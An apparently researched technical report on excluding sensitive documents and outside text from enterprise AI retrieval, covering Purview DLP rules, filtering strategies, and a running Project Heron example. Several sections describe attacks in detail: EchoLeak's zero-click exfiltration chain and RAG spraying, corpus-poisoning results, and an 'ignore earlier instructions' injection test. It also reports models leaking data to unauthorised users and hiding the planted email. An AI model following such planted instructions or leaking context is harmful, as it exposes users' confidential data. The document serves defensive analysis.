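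New files can also lack labels. SharePoint may take a few minutes to label an uploaded file, and it labels a file made in a desktop app only after the user closes the app. *Issues with Default Sensitivity Labels in SharePoint Document Libraries*, a practitioner's blog post, describes files that still had no label hours after the app was closed. The label appeared when the author opened the file in a browser or in Microsoft Teams. The author reproduced the problem in two separate SharePoint environments.

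Copilot Chat does not recognise labels or encryption on data that firms bring in from outside sources through plugins and connectors. Microsoft notes that most of this data has no labels. One exception is data from Power BI, Microsoft's tool for business reports, where a report labelled Confidential would reach Copilot with no recognised label.

A label on a site or team does not pass to the content people put there. A message posted in the Heron team's Confidential workspace in Teams, for example, does not get a Confidential label. Copilot also doesn't recognise the separate labels that protect Teams chats and meetings, so text copied from a protected chat into a new document loses the label. Text copied from a file can lose its label too, because the label is in the file's metadata. If an engineer pastes two budget figures from the board paper into a new project note, the note starts with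 the engineer's default label, perhaps General. Unless a classifier catches the figures, an assistant that excludes the board paper can still retrieve them from the note.

Finally, the index can be out of date. Azure AI Search uses each label as it stood at the indexer's last run, and the shortest interval between scheduled runs is five minutes. If a firm runs the indexer every night and someone raises a document from General to Highly Confidential at nine in the morning, the search treats it as General for the rest of the day. Deleted documents can also stay in the index. Microsoft acknowledged a fault in the November 2025 version of label support that stopped the indexer from removing documents marked for deletion at the source.

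Indexing delays can also mislead people who test a label. Tony Redmond, in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, labelled documents to block Copilot from processing their contents. Copilot Chat did not list them at first because the index had not yet been updated, and Redmond thought the label had hidden them. Copilot later listed the documents but could not summarise them. Their titles were also searchable because sensitivity labels do not protect metadata, so a file called "downsizing plan" can give away a secret even if its contents stay blocked.

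## Keeping restricted documents out of retrieval

To keep the Project Heron board paper away from the assistant, the firm needs a rule that acts on the paper's Highly Confidential label, because the label alone does not keep it out. The firm must also decide where in the retrieval process to apply the rule. That decision affects injection too, because removing the board paper can make room in the prompt for text from outside the firm.

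### Permission and exclusion

Permission determines whether a user may open a file. Exclusion determines whether the model may process it. If P(u) is the set of documents that user u may open, and R is the restricted class, the assistant may use

P(u) \ R

which means the documents in P(u) that are not in R. The finance director may open the board paper, so it belongs to the director's set P(u). Once the firm puts the paper in R, the assistant can't use it to answer the director's questions, although the director can still open and read it.

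*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives an example of why a firm might need to exclude documents from retrieval. An analyst can read a library of board packs because someone gave a project group access three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, it summarizes a Highly Confidential file. The access controls worked as designed, because the analyst had permission to read the file.

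Such leftover permissions did less harm when people had to find the files themselves. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told Fortune that firms assumed enough friction would deter curious employees when they built their permission systems, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Zenity profits from this concern, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*).

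Correcting the firm's permissions would be the better remedy for the analyst, because exclusion still leaves the analyst able to open the board packs by hand. It would not solve the problem for the finance director, who has every right to read the Heron board paper. When the director asks about the project, correct permissions still allow the paper into the same context as the supplier's email, and an instruction planted in the email could direct the model to leak the paper. Exclusion prevents this, but then the assistant can't help the director with the board paper at all.

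### Four places to enforce exclusion

The earliest point at which a system can exclude restricted documents is indexing. If the index doesn't hold a board paper's text, the system can't retrieve it for any question, even if a filter fails. But this excludes the text for everyone, so a firm that wanted the assistant to use board papers for directors but not for other staff would need a second index. If someone raises a document's label after it has been indexed, the change takes effect only once the system has deleted the text from the index.

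With a pre-filter, the index holds the restricted text, but the system removes barred documents before the similarity search ranks the rest. The rule can vary by user. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, offers metadata filters that can do this. A developer stores attributes, such as a label, with each document and attaches a condition to the search. The filter depends on those attributes being correct, just as label support in Azure AI Search depends on the developer mapping labels to chunks.

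With a post-filter, the system ranks everything, takes the top results and then removes the barred ones. It must remove them before any language model processes the results, including one that only re-ranks them, or restricted text will reach the model.

The last option is to leave the restricted text in the context and tell the model in the prompt not to disclose it. This is not strictly source exclusion, because nothing outside the model prevents it from disclosing the text.

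The two filters can give different results. If D is the set of documents that the search covers, then

pre-filter: topₖ(D \ R)

post-filter: topₖ(D) \ R

Pre-filtering returns every passage that post-filtering returns, because removing competing passages never lowers a passage's rank. If m of the original top k passages were restricted, post-filtering leaves k − m passages. Pre-filtering fills the m empty places with the next-best permitted passages, if there are enough of them.

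Suppose the firm excludes Highly Confidential documents and the assistant still retrieves three passages about Project Heron.

| Where the firm enforces the rule | Passages in the context | Passages from outside the firm | Board paper in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Email, project note, board paper | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Never indexing | Email, project note, web page | 2 of 3 | No |
| Pre-filter | Email, project note, web page | 2 of 3 | No |
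| Post-filter | Email, project note | 1 of 2 | No |
| Instruction in the prompt | Email, project note, board paper | 1 of 3 | Yes |

Never indexing restricted documents and pre-filtering them both let in the web page, and they also lower the score an attacker's new passage needs to be retrieved. Without exclusion, the passage has to score above 0.81 to displace the board paper from third place. With either method, it only has to beat the web page's 0.74. A passage scoring 0.78 would therefore be retrieved under either method but not under the post-filter, which removes the board paper only after it has taken a place in the ranking.

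This is a point in favour of post-filtering, but post-filtering can leave answers incomplete. Restricted documents tend to cluster around certain subjects, so the top three results for a question about board strategy might all be restricted, leaving the assistant with nothing. Developers can compensate by retrieving more candidates than they need. If a share q of the top-ranked passages is restricted, the system must fetch about k/(1 − q) candidates to end up with k. For ten passages with 30% restricted, that means about 15. But fetching extra candidates removes the advantage over a pre-filter. In the Heron case, a search that fetches four candidates, drops the board paper and keeps the best three ends up with the email, the note and the web page.

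Outside text can also enter an answer when a label blocks a document. In an example from Practical 365, a label stopped Copilot from extracting a document's text when a user asked for its main points. Copilot produced a summary anyway, using the model's existing knowledge and a Bing web search. It called the result "a general overview", and none of the main strategies it listed were in the document. This result would pass a test that only covered leaked secrets, even though the assistant had replaced a trusted document with text that could have come from anyone who publishes on the web.

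### Whether models obey access rules

An instruction in the prompt takes the least work of the four options, and it avoids the refilling problem because it removes nothing. Its value depends on whether models follow it. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested this with a fictional company of 45,233 employees, whose records they adapted from a public dataset. They gave each model the record of the employee in question, mixed with five others to imitate retrieval, and two access rules: all employees may see their own data, and they may see someone else's only if they work in human resources or are that person's supervisor.

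The researchers tested seven models on three sets of 3,500 questions. The models had to answer legitimate requests, such as a supervisor asking for a team member's salary, with only the requested fact, and unauthorised requests with a fixed refusal sentence. This fixed format let software grade nearly all the answers.

| Model | Legitimate requests answered correctly | Unauthorised requests refused correctly |
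|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 34.6% |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 94.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 97.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48.1% | 10.1% |

Even the best model, Grok-2, failed to refuse about a third of the unauthorised requests. Llama 3.3 had the highest score on legitimate requests, but mainly because it gave out accurate data to almost anyone who asked. When GPT-4o mini failed, it often gave invented or badly formatted answers, whereas the other models mostly disclosed the data.

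In a further test, users lied about who they were in messages formatted like the operator's instructions. GPT-4o mini did best, handling 51% of these messages correctly. R1-Qwen handled 14% correctly, although it had done about as well as the other open models in earlier tests.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules more reliably. The task was also easy, with two rules and tidy records, and an ordinary database could have enforced the rules without error. The experiment tested lies from the user, not instructions hidden in a retrieved document. In the Heron prompt, the model would have to keep the board paper secret while processing an email whose author might be trying to extract it.

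Fazlija and colleagues do not consider filters sufficient. They point out that one personnel file may hold both public job descriptions and private performance reports, so a filter that works on whole documents must either block harmless text or release sensitive text. Several harmless passages can also reveal a secret when a model combines them. They want to supplement conventional controls with models that understand access rules. This seems reasonable, since a model that ignores its access instructions can disclose only what the conventional controls have let through.

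### Redacting before the model answers

Redaction is worth considering for files that mix sensitive and non-sensitive text, because it removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. In *SD-RAG*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) have a language model redact the retrieved text before a separate model call answers the question from it.

The data owner writes constraints in ordinary language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. During indexing, the system attaches each constraint to the chunks most similar to it. When a question comes in, the system retrieves the relevant chunks, picks the constraints that best apply to them, and has a model redact the text accordingly. The redacting model never receives the user's question, so a hostile question cannot instruct it to skip the redaction. It either replaces sensitive phrases with placeholders or rewrites the whole text in vaguer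 terms, and the answering model receives only the redacted version.

Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with a baseline that put the constraints, the unredacted text and the question into one prompt. Their test material was a set of 20 short articles that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, each with questions that a model could answer without revealing anything sensitive. They ran the systems on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. For an answer A, the privacy score is

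P(A) = (relevant constraints that A respects) / (all constraints relevant to A)

An answer scores 0.5 if it should hide the names of a patient and a doctor but reveals the doctor's. The researchers detected violations by searching answers for telltale words, such as the doctor's surname. A second score measured completeness, meaning how well an answer covered the harmless facts in a reference answer.

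To test injection, they added a handwritten instruction to the user's question, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and output everything in its context.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, with injection | Completeness, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting before the answer | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Placeholders before the answer | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

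The paper's headline improvement of up to 58% is in percentage points. Under injection, the score nearly quadruples, from 0.20 to 0.78. On ordinary questions, it rises by 32 points. The baseline broke about half of the relevant constraints even without an attack, which agrees with Fazlija and colleagues' results.

Redaction still breaks about a fifth of the constraints, so it is a weak substitute for excluding a document that must stay secret. It also needs at least one extra model call, and the more private method was slower. A determined attacker can sometimes work out what was redacted. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker knows that a police database contains only one John Doe and asks what offence John Doe committed. The system hides the name and replies that a man did not pay for parking, so the attacker can be fairly sure that the man is John Doe.

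The most serious limitation for retrieval is that Al Masoud and colleagues assumed every stored document was trustworthy and put the hostile instruction only in the question. They acknowledge that a malicious chunk could switch off the redaction. If the redacting model processed the Heron email and board paper together, an instruction in the email might cause it to leave the budget figures in place. The firm could reduce this risk by redacting each document in a separate call, so that the email could not affect the redaction of the board paper. The email and the redacted paper would still appear together in the final prompt, but the figures would be gone if the redaction had worked.

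### Default exclusion and block-lists

Whichever point of enforcement a firm chooses, it has to define the restricted class. A block-list names the labels to keep out and admits everything else. Default exclusion names the labels to let in and keeps out everything else. If B is the set of blocked labels and A the set of admitted ones, then the system admits a document d under each rule when

block-list: label(d) ∉ B

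default exclusion: label(d) ∈ A

If every document had a correct label from a fixed list, a firm could get the same result from a block-list or from default exclusion. The results differ for documents that have no label, or have one that nobody anticipated when writing the rule, such as the supplier's own "Confidential" marking or a new label that the firm introduces later. A block-list admits these documents, while default exclusion keeps them out.

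Suppose 30,000 of a firm's 100,000 documents have no label, and 600 of those are restricted. A block-list that excludes only documents labelled as restricted would leave those 600 available to the assistant. Excluding all unlabelled documents by default would remove them, but also 29,400 unrestricted documents, 49 for each restricted one. The assistant would then miss a lot of useful material, and staff might respond by pasting text into it by hand. Default exclusion is more practical for a small, well-labelled collection than for a whole company.

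Default labels can undo the benefit of default exclusion. If the firm's software marks every new document General, and the rule admits General documents, the assistant can retrieve any document that nobody has reviewed. In practice, the rule is then a block-list. To avoid this, the rule would have to distinguish a General label that a person chose from one that software applied.

Default exclusion can also block injected text as a side effect, because text from outside the firm often has no sensitivity label. If the Heron email and web page are unlabelled, a block-list lets both through, while a rule that admits only documents labelled General keeps both out. The sensitivity rule would then stop a planted instruction even though nobody had assessed who wrote the text. This protection is accidental, and it would disappear if the firm labelled incoming email General or exempted the mailbox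 from the rule so that the assistant could answer questions about messages.

### The Purview rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft sells a form of exclusion as part of Purview's data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that restrict what people and software can do with sensitive data. An administrator creates a policy for Copilot with a rule that prevents Copilot from processing any file or email that has one of the chosen sensitivity labels. In Microsoft's example, a company excludes items labelled Personal or Highly Confidential.

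The rule does not change anyone's permissions or hide the item from search. Microsoft explains that a blocked item can still appear among an answer's citations, though Copilot doesn't use its content. For protecting a secret, this resembles a post-filter, because the search finds the item before the rule withholds its text. In a test for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the tester emailed a message labelled Confidential about a made-up Project Bunny and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose its content, which would have been enough to tell someone that a Project Bunny existed.

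Users get a notice when the rule has affected a reply. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, shows a Copilot notice that some relevant content was left out because of the organisation's policy, with a link that administrators can now point to their own guidance. This is better than giving an incomplete answer without warning, but it also reveals to the user that relevant restricted content exists.

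The rule at first protected only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but its coverage expanded during 2026. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the service that enforces the rule in Office apps looked up each file's label by its online address, so it could not check a file on a laptop. Microsoft changed Word, Excel and PowerPoint to pass the label to the service directly, so the rule covers files open in those apps wherever they are stored. A June update to the notice, reproduced in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), gave the end of June as the expected completion date.

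*Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reports that by November the same policy also covered Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for carrying out tasks. The remaining gaps concern particular kinds of content.

| Content | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Labelled file in SharePoint or OneDrive | Withholds the content, but Copilot may still cite the file |
| Labelled Word, Excel or PowerPoint file stored elsewhere | Withholds the content from Copilot in those apps |
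| Labelled email sent on or after 1 January 2025 | Withholds the content, but Copilot may still cite the email |
| Older email | Nothing |
| Calendar invitation | Nothing |
| File that a user uploads with a prompt | Nothing, because DLP does not scan it |
| File or email without a label | Nothing |

Several of these gaps could matter for Project Heron. If the finance director emailed the first budget to the project manager in December 2024, Copilot can still use that message, whatever its label. An invitation to the board meeting might contain the agenda and the proposed new delivery date. The rule would keep Copilot from retrieving the board paper, but if the director uploads the paper with a question about the project, it can still end up in the context with the supplier's email.

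Microsoft has announced scanning for attachments, but files that users upload or link to in prompts will remain unscanned until the feature enters preview, according to Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a practitioner's summary of Microsoft's November conference. Most of the features announced there are due to enter preview in January 2027.

New rules also take time to work. Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports a much longer delay for two new kinds of policy, one of which was meant to keep external email away from Copilot. The Purview portal showed that the policies had been distributed days before they started blocking anything. Redmond did not test the label rule, so four hours may still be right for it. But an administrator who relies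 on the portal's status could believe that a rule is protecting documents when it isn't. Even where a rule was already in force, a code error in early 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise some confidential emails.

Bertram recommends testing the rule. The administrator creates a labelled file, asks Copilot about it before the policy exists, and keeps the answer as a baseline. After running the policy in simulation and then enforcing it, the administrator asks the same question again. The tutorial also has readers test what the block does not cover, such as citations and uploaded files. Comparing the two answers would be just as useful for spotting sources that replace the excluded file. If the second answer cites a web page or an outside email that the first did not, the exclusion has brought in more untrusted text.

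The gap for unlabelled files is harder to close because the rule is a block-list that can only match labels. Bertram notes that it therefore can't include a catch-all for unlabelled files. Even a firm that blocks every label except Public and General leaves its unlabelled files open to Copilot, and has to label them before the rule can block them.

Microsoft has made labelling old files somewhat easier. A feature that applies a library's default label to them was still in development in July but had arrived by November. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, welcomes the feature but notes that an organisation can have only one policy of this type, covering ten sites. Microsoft is also raising the general limit on automatic labelling fivefold, to 500,000 files a day, according to *Information security and compliance*.

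Another approach is to exclude files by their content. Microsoft plans a Purview control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if a classifier has already identified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both preview and general release. Secrecy would then depend less on complete labelling, but the control would still be a block-list, so an unlabelled board paper would stay available to Cowork if the classifier had missed it.

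### Encryption and the Office setting

A firm can also attach the restriction to the file itself with a sensitivity label. If the label encrypts the file, Copilot needs the VIEW and EXTRACT rights to work with the content. EXTRACT is the right to copy text out of the file. If the label grants only VIEW, employees can read the file but Copilot cannot summarise it.

Bertram explains that this works everywhere, including in services that the DLP rule does not cover. For example, the DLP rule doesn't apply to a board paper that the director uploads with a prompt, but the encryption stays on the file and still withholds the right to extract its text. People can't copy from the file either, so the director could not paste a paragraph of the board paper into a reply to a colleague. For this reason, Bertram suggests the method for a few files that no machine should ever process.

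Double Key Encryption is stricter still. The organisation holds one of the two keys needed to open a file and Microsoft holds the other, so Microsoft's services cannot decrypt the file alone. It suits organisations whose rules forbid any one supplier from holding all the keys to a file, but they must run their own key service.

The third method is a label setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices, which stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending the content of labelled files and emails to Microsoft for analysis. This prevents Copilot from working on the content inside those apps, but it also blocks some other features, including text prediction and the sensitivity label recommendations that help to keep labels accurate. In October 2026 Microsoft widened the block to all content-analysis features in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity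 Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that the change applies automatically to existing labels.

Despite its name, the setting is a poor way to keep documents out of retrieval. Microsoft says the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat, where an employee would probably ask about Project Heron. In Practical 365's test, Copilot Chat could not summarise such documents, so the setting may sometimes block more than Microsoft promises, but a firm can't rely on that.

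| Method | Where it stops Copilot | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rule | In Copilot and Cowork, apart from the gaps above | Copilot's help with the file |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Everywhere | Copilot's help, and the ability to copy text |
| BlockContentAnalysisServices | In Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Copilot's help and other analysis features in those apps |

A firm might combine the methods by using the DLP rule for everything labelled Highly Confidential and adding encryption without EXTRACT for the board papers. Copilot then could not read an uploaded copy of a board paper, and staff could still copy text from less critical files.

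## Keeping outside text out of retrieval

The supplier's email about Project Heron has no restrictive sensitivity label, so a rule that blocks documents by sensitivity label leaves it in the prompt. To remove it, the firm needs a rule based on who could have written a document, which is what an integrity label records. This rule doesn't inspect the text, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording and has to get the text into a source the firm trusts.

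### Ranking sources by who can write to them

The firm can rank each source by the least trusted person who is able to write to it.

| Level | Who can write to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few named employees | Board papers, HR policies, project notes |
| 2 | Any employee | Internal wiki, email between colleagues |
| 3 | Outsiders the firm has chosen | Folder shared with the supplier |
| 4 | Anyone | Email from outside, public web pages |

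A mailbox doesn't fit on one level, because it holds messages from colleagues and from strangers, so the system has to rank each message separately. The firm then chooses a maximum level m, and the search covers only documents for which

level(d) ≤ m

With m = 2, the assistant uses only sources that outsiders cannot write to.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter arrangement, in which the assistant uses internal sources by default, adds outside text only when the user explicitly asks for it, and draws each answer from a single level of trust. If the finance director asks how Project Heron is going, the search covers internal documents. If the director asks what the supplier wrote last week, the search covers outside email and leaves out the board paper. An instruction in the email could still distort the second answer, but it could not make the model leak figures that are not in the context.

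The separation has to cover the conversation as well as the search. If the director asks about the board paper and then about the supplier's email in the same chat, the figures from the first answer are still in the context when the assistant retrieves the email. The assistant would have to answer the second question without the chat history.

Many everyday requests also don't specify a level. A user who asks for a summary of recent emails probably wants messages from both colleagues and outsiders, so the assistant would have to write two summaries in separate contexts. Some questions need both levels at once. To check whether the supplier's delivery date matches the one the board approved, the director would have to ask about each date separately and compare the answers.

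### Project Heron without outside text

Suppose the firm removes the excluded documents before the search ranks the rest, and the assistant still retrieves up to three passages.

| What the firm excludes | Passages in the context | Passages from outside the firm | Board paper in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Email, project note, board paper | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Sensitive documents | Email, project note, web page | 2 of 3 | No |
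| Outside text | Project note, board paper, HR policy | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Both | Project note, HR policy | 0 of 2 | No |

When the firm excludes outside text, the HR policy takes third place with a similarity of only 0.41. It adds nothing useful, and a minimum score would remove it. The context includes the board paper but no outside text that could direct the model to leak it. The answer can include the budget and the board's decisions, but not the supplier's own account of the delivery. If the supplier's email reports a delay that nobody has added to the project note, the assistant may answer that the project is on schedule.

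Excluding both classes removes the secret and the outsider's text. The assistant then has only one relevant document, the project note, which the director could simply open. The answer would contain neither the board's budget figures nor the supplier's news.

A pre-filter suits outside text better than a post-filter because it removes that text before ranking, so only internal documents can fill the results. A post-filter runs after the results are chosen, which would let an attacker block answers. If the system retrieves three documents, three planted emails that outrank everything else would take all three places, and the filter would then remove them and leave the assistant with no documents to use.

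### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The two companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers.

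GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both sources rate the threat to confidential data as high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumes that the damage can spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. It was enough for the victim to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the stages:

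1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot a question on a matching topic, Copilot retrieves the email and adds it to the context.
2. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions misses the email, because the attacker has worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and has not mentioned AI.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context, and writes it into a web address in the answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter does not recognise a less common way of writing them.
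4. The address is that of an image, so the victim's browser tries to load it automatically. The browser accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. The request goes through that service to the attacker's server, with the secret in it.

The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would not have learned from the answer that an outside message had influenced it.

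For the first stage to work, the search had to retrieve the email for questions the attacker could not predict. Aim Labs used a technique it calls RAG spraying, which spreads the planted text over many topics. An attacker can send many emails or, as Aim Labs did, one long email that the system cuts into chunks. Each chunk had a heading on a different office topic, such as staff leave, followed by the same instructions, so the chunks matched many different questions.

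A simple calculation shows why this helps. If planted text comes up for a share q of an employee's questions, the chance that it reaches the model at least once in n questions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one chunk comes up for 2% of questions, it has an 18% chance of reaching the model at least once in ten questions. Twenty such chunks on topics that do not overlap would come up for 40% of questions, and the chance of at least one reaching the model in ten questions would be more than 99%. Ravia reports that spraying was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often this happened.

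Aim Labs calls the central weakness an "LLM scope violation". It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia considers this a type of indirect prompt injection but thinks it deserves its own name, because engineers can design protections against a specific fault. Aim Security sold such a protection, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term. The definition is still useful because it identifies two things that must be in the same context, an outsider's instructions and the organisation's data. A system can keep them apart by drawing each answer from sources at a single level of trust.

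### Which measures would have stopped EchoLeak

The theft needed every stage to succeed, so a measure that reliably stopped any one of them would have prevented it.

| Stage | Measure that could have broken it |
|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | Excluding outside email |
| The classifier misses the instructions | A better classifier, until attackers find new wording |
| The model finds a secret in its context | Excluding sensitive documents, but only for secrets in those documents |
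| The model writes the secret into a web address | Removing outside addresses from answers, however the model writes them |
| The browser loads the image | Approving only domains that cannot pass the request on |

Excluding sensitive documents would have limited the theft but not prevented it. According to Ravia, an attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including retrieved files, the whole chat history, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names. A rule that blocked Highly Confidential files would have protected the Heron board paper, but not an unlabelled file or a secret the director had typed earlier in the chat.

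Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's documentation from July 2025 fits this claim. At the time, administrators could set only a sensitivity label as the condition in the DLP rule for Copilot, so they could not use it to block outside senders.

Microsoft had been planning to give administrators control over which emails Copilot could summarise. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces the entry for this control from Microsoft's product roadmap. The entry is dated 15 April 2025, three months after Aim Labs found the flaw, and lists a preview in May and release in June. Reddy and Gujral also mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict outside communications in some contexts. A roadmap entry and second-hand reports are weak evidence that administrators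 could use such a control before the repair. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation of the DLP rule still listed no condition for outside senders.

Reddy and Gujral argue that the EchoLeak attack "fails by design" if an assistant never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This does not contradict Aim Labs, since a measure can work in principle without being available as a setting. But Reddy and Gujral's paper is inconsistent about how well the measure works. In a table of eight defences, they mark an internal-only default as a success against the LLM scope violation and as a failure against zero-click theft.

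The failure mark is theoretical, according to the table's caption. The accompanying text refers to "our tests", but according to the limitations section, the researchers ran no experiments and worked only from public information.

One possible explanation is that "never" and "by default" describe different rules. If outside emails are excluded only by default, a user can still ask Copilot to summarise one, which brings it into the context, and the rule doesn't stop the browser from loading an image afterwards. But Reddy and Gujral don't offer this explanation, and it fits poorly with their success mark for the scope violation, which would also be possible in that situation.

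If Copilot never retrieves the email, the model never receives the attacker's instructions and the later stages cannot begin. An outright block on outside email would therefore have stopped EchoLeak in the form Aim Labs described. An internal-only default would have stopped it for ordinary questions about internal work. That default could have failed when a user asked for outside email, unless the assistant also kept internal data out of the answer.

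### Microsoft's rule for outside email

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announced a DLP rule of this kind in May 2026, and the public preview began in June. General release has slipped from January to June 2027. The rule is off until a firm's administrators turn it on. According to Microsoft's roadmap, it also covers custom assistants that firms build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

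The rule compares each email sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains. If the domain is not on the list, Copilot cannot use the email in an answer, summarise it or cite it, though the email stays in the user's inbox. This is stricter than the label rule, which still allows citations. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* shows that Copilot tells users when it has withheld information.

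Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports a test with a message from Google about its payment service. With the DLP rule on, Copilot could not find the message. The rule also applied to email that arrived before the administrator turned it on. This is useful for security, because an attacker's email may already be in the mailbox, but users may suddenly get different answers to the same question.

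A company that runs several Microsoft 365 organisations can join up to five of them into a group whose members trust each other, but the exclusion rule still treats email from other members as outside email. The parent company's answers would therefore leave out a subsidiary's messages.

The rule would not be enough on its own for Project Heron. It removes the supplier's email, but the public web page then moves up to third place. The context now holds the project note, the board paper and the web page, so it still combines a secret with text from outside the firm. Microsoft has a separate rule that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive information, such as a credit card number. An ordinary question about Project Heron would not trigger it unless the firm had defined a matching type of sensitive information. To exclude all outside text, a firm has to find every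 route by which it can enter, not just email.

### Outside text in internal sources

A check on the sender's domain can also treat outside text as internal. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule evaluates only the email's metadata, not its body. If the project manager forwards the supplier's email to the finance director, the new message contains all of the supplier's text but comes from the firm's own domain, so the rule treats it as internal. The same happens when an employee's reply quotes the supplier's message. An attacker can therefore get past the rule by writing something that an employee has an ordinary reason to forward.

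Pasting has the same effect in files. If an engineer copies the supplier's delivery terms into the project note, neither the note's author nor its folder shows that part of the text came from outside.

Shared folders give outside text a more direct route into retrieval. Suppose the supplier can edit a delivery schedule on the firm's SharePoint site. A rule that admits everything on SharePoint as internal would admit the schedule, although an outsider can change it at any time. The ranking above puts the schedule at level 3, so a maximum of 2 would keep it out, but only if the system checks who can edit each folder. Guest accounts raise the same issue.

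An attacker who takes over an employee's account can use that employee's rights to send internal emails, edit the wiki or add a file to the project folder, and rules about origin will treat the text as the employee's own. A firm can limit the damage by setting the maximum at level 1 for its most important questions, so that the attacker would need the account of one of a few named people.

The rule is still useful despite these gaps. It stops outsiders from putting text before the model just by sending an email, so an attacker needs a stolen account, edit rights on a shared folder, or an employee who passes the text on. However, an attacker who finds such a gap may need to use it only once.

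### How few planted texts an attack needs

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants texts in a document store so that a system retrieves them for a chosen question and gives the attacker's answer. The planted text has to rank highly enough for the system to retrieve it, and then has to make the model produce that answer. In PoisonedRAG (2024), Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, or roughly two for every million texts in the store.

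Later researchers have often worked with a single text. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) starts with a genuine-looking document on the right topic and adjusts it to keep it fluent and highly ranked after the false claim is added.

| Store | Planted texts per question | Planted text in the top ten | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 361,000 passages | 1 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
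| MS MARCO, 8.8 million passages | 1 | 81.3% | 54.8% |

If the attack works only when the system retrieves the planted text, about two-thirds of the retrieved texts changed the answer. The results were almost the same for the second store, which is more than 20 times as large as the first. Qian also ran a test on a sample from a collection of 21 million passages. Planted texts made up only 0.016% of that store, but the planted text still reached the top ten 74.2% of the time. A large store therefore offers little protection, because the planted text has to outrank only the passages on its own topic.

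*ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one planted document per question. *Joint-GCG* (2025) tunes planted text for the search and the model's answer at the same time, which raised the success rate over earlier attacks by 5% on average and 25% at most. The planted text succeeded up to 57% of the time against models it was not tuned for, so attackers do not always need to know which model a firm uses.

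The success rates do not show which attack is best because, as Xu and colleagues warn, studies differ in what the attacker knows, how much text the attacker may plant, and how researchers measure success. Most of these attacks target questions chosen in advance, but 31 of the 64 attack studies in their survey cover attacks with broader aims, such as slanting answers to any future question about a company or extracting as much of a store's contents as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies address such attacks.

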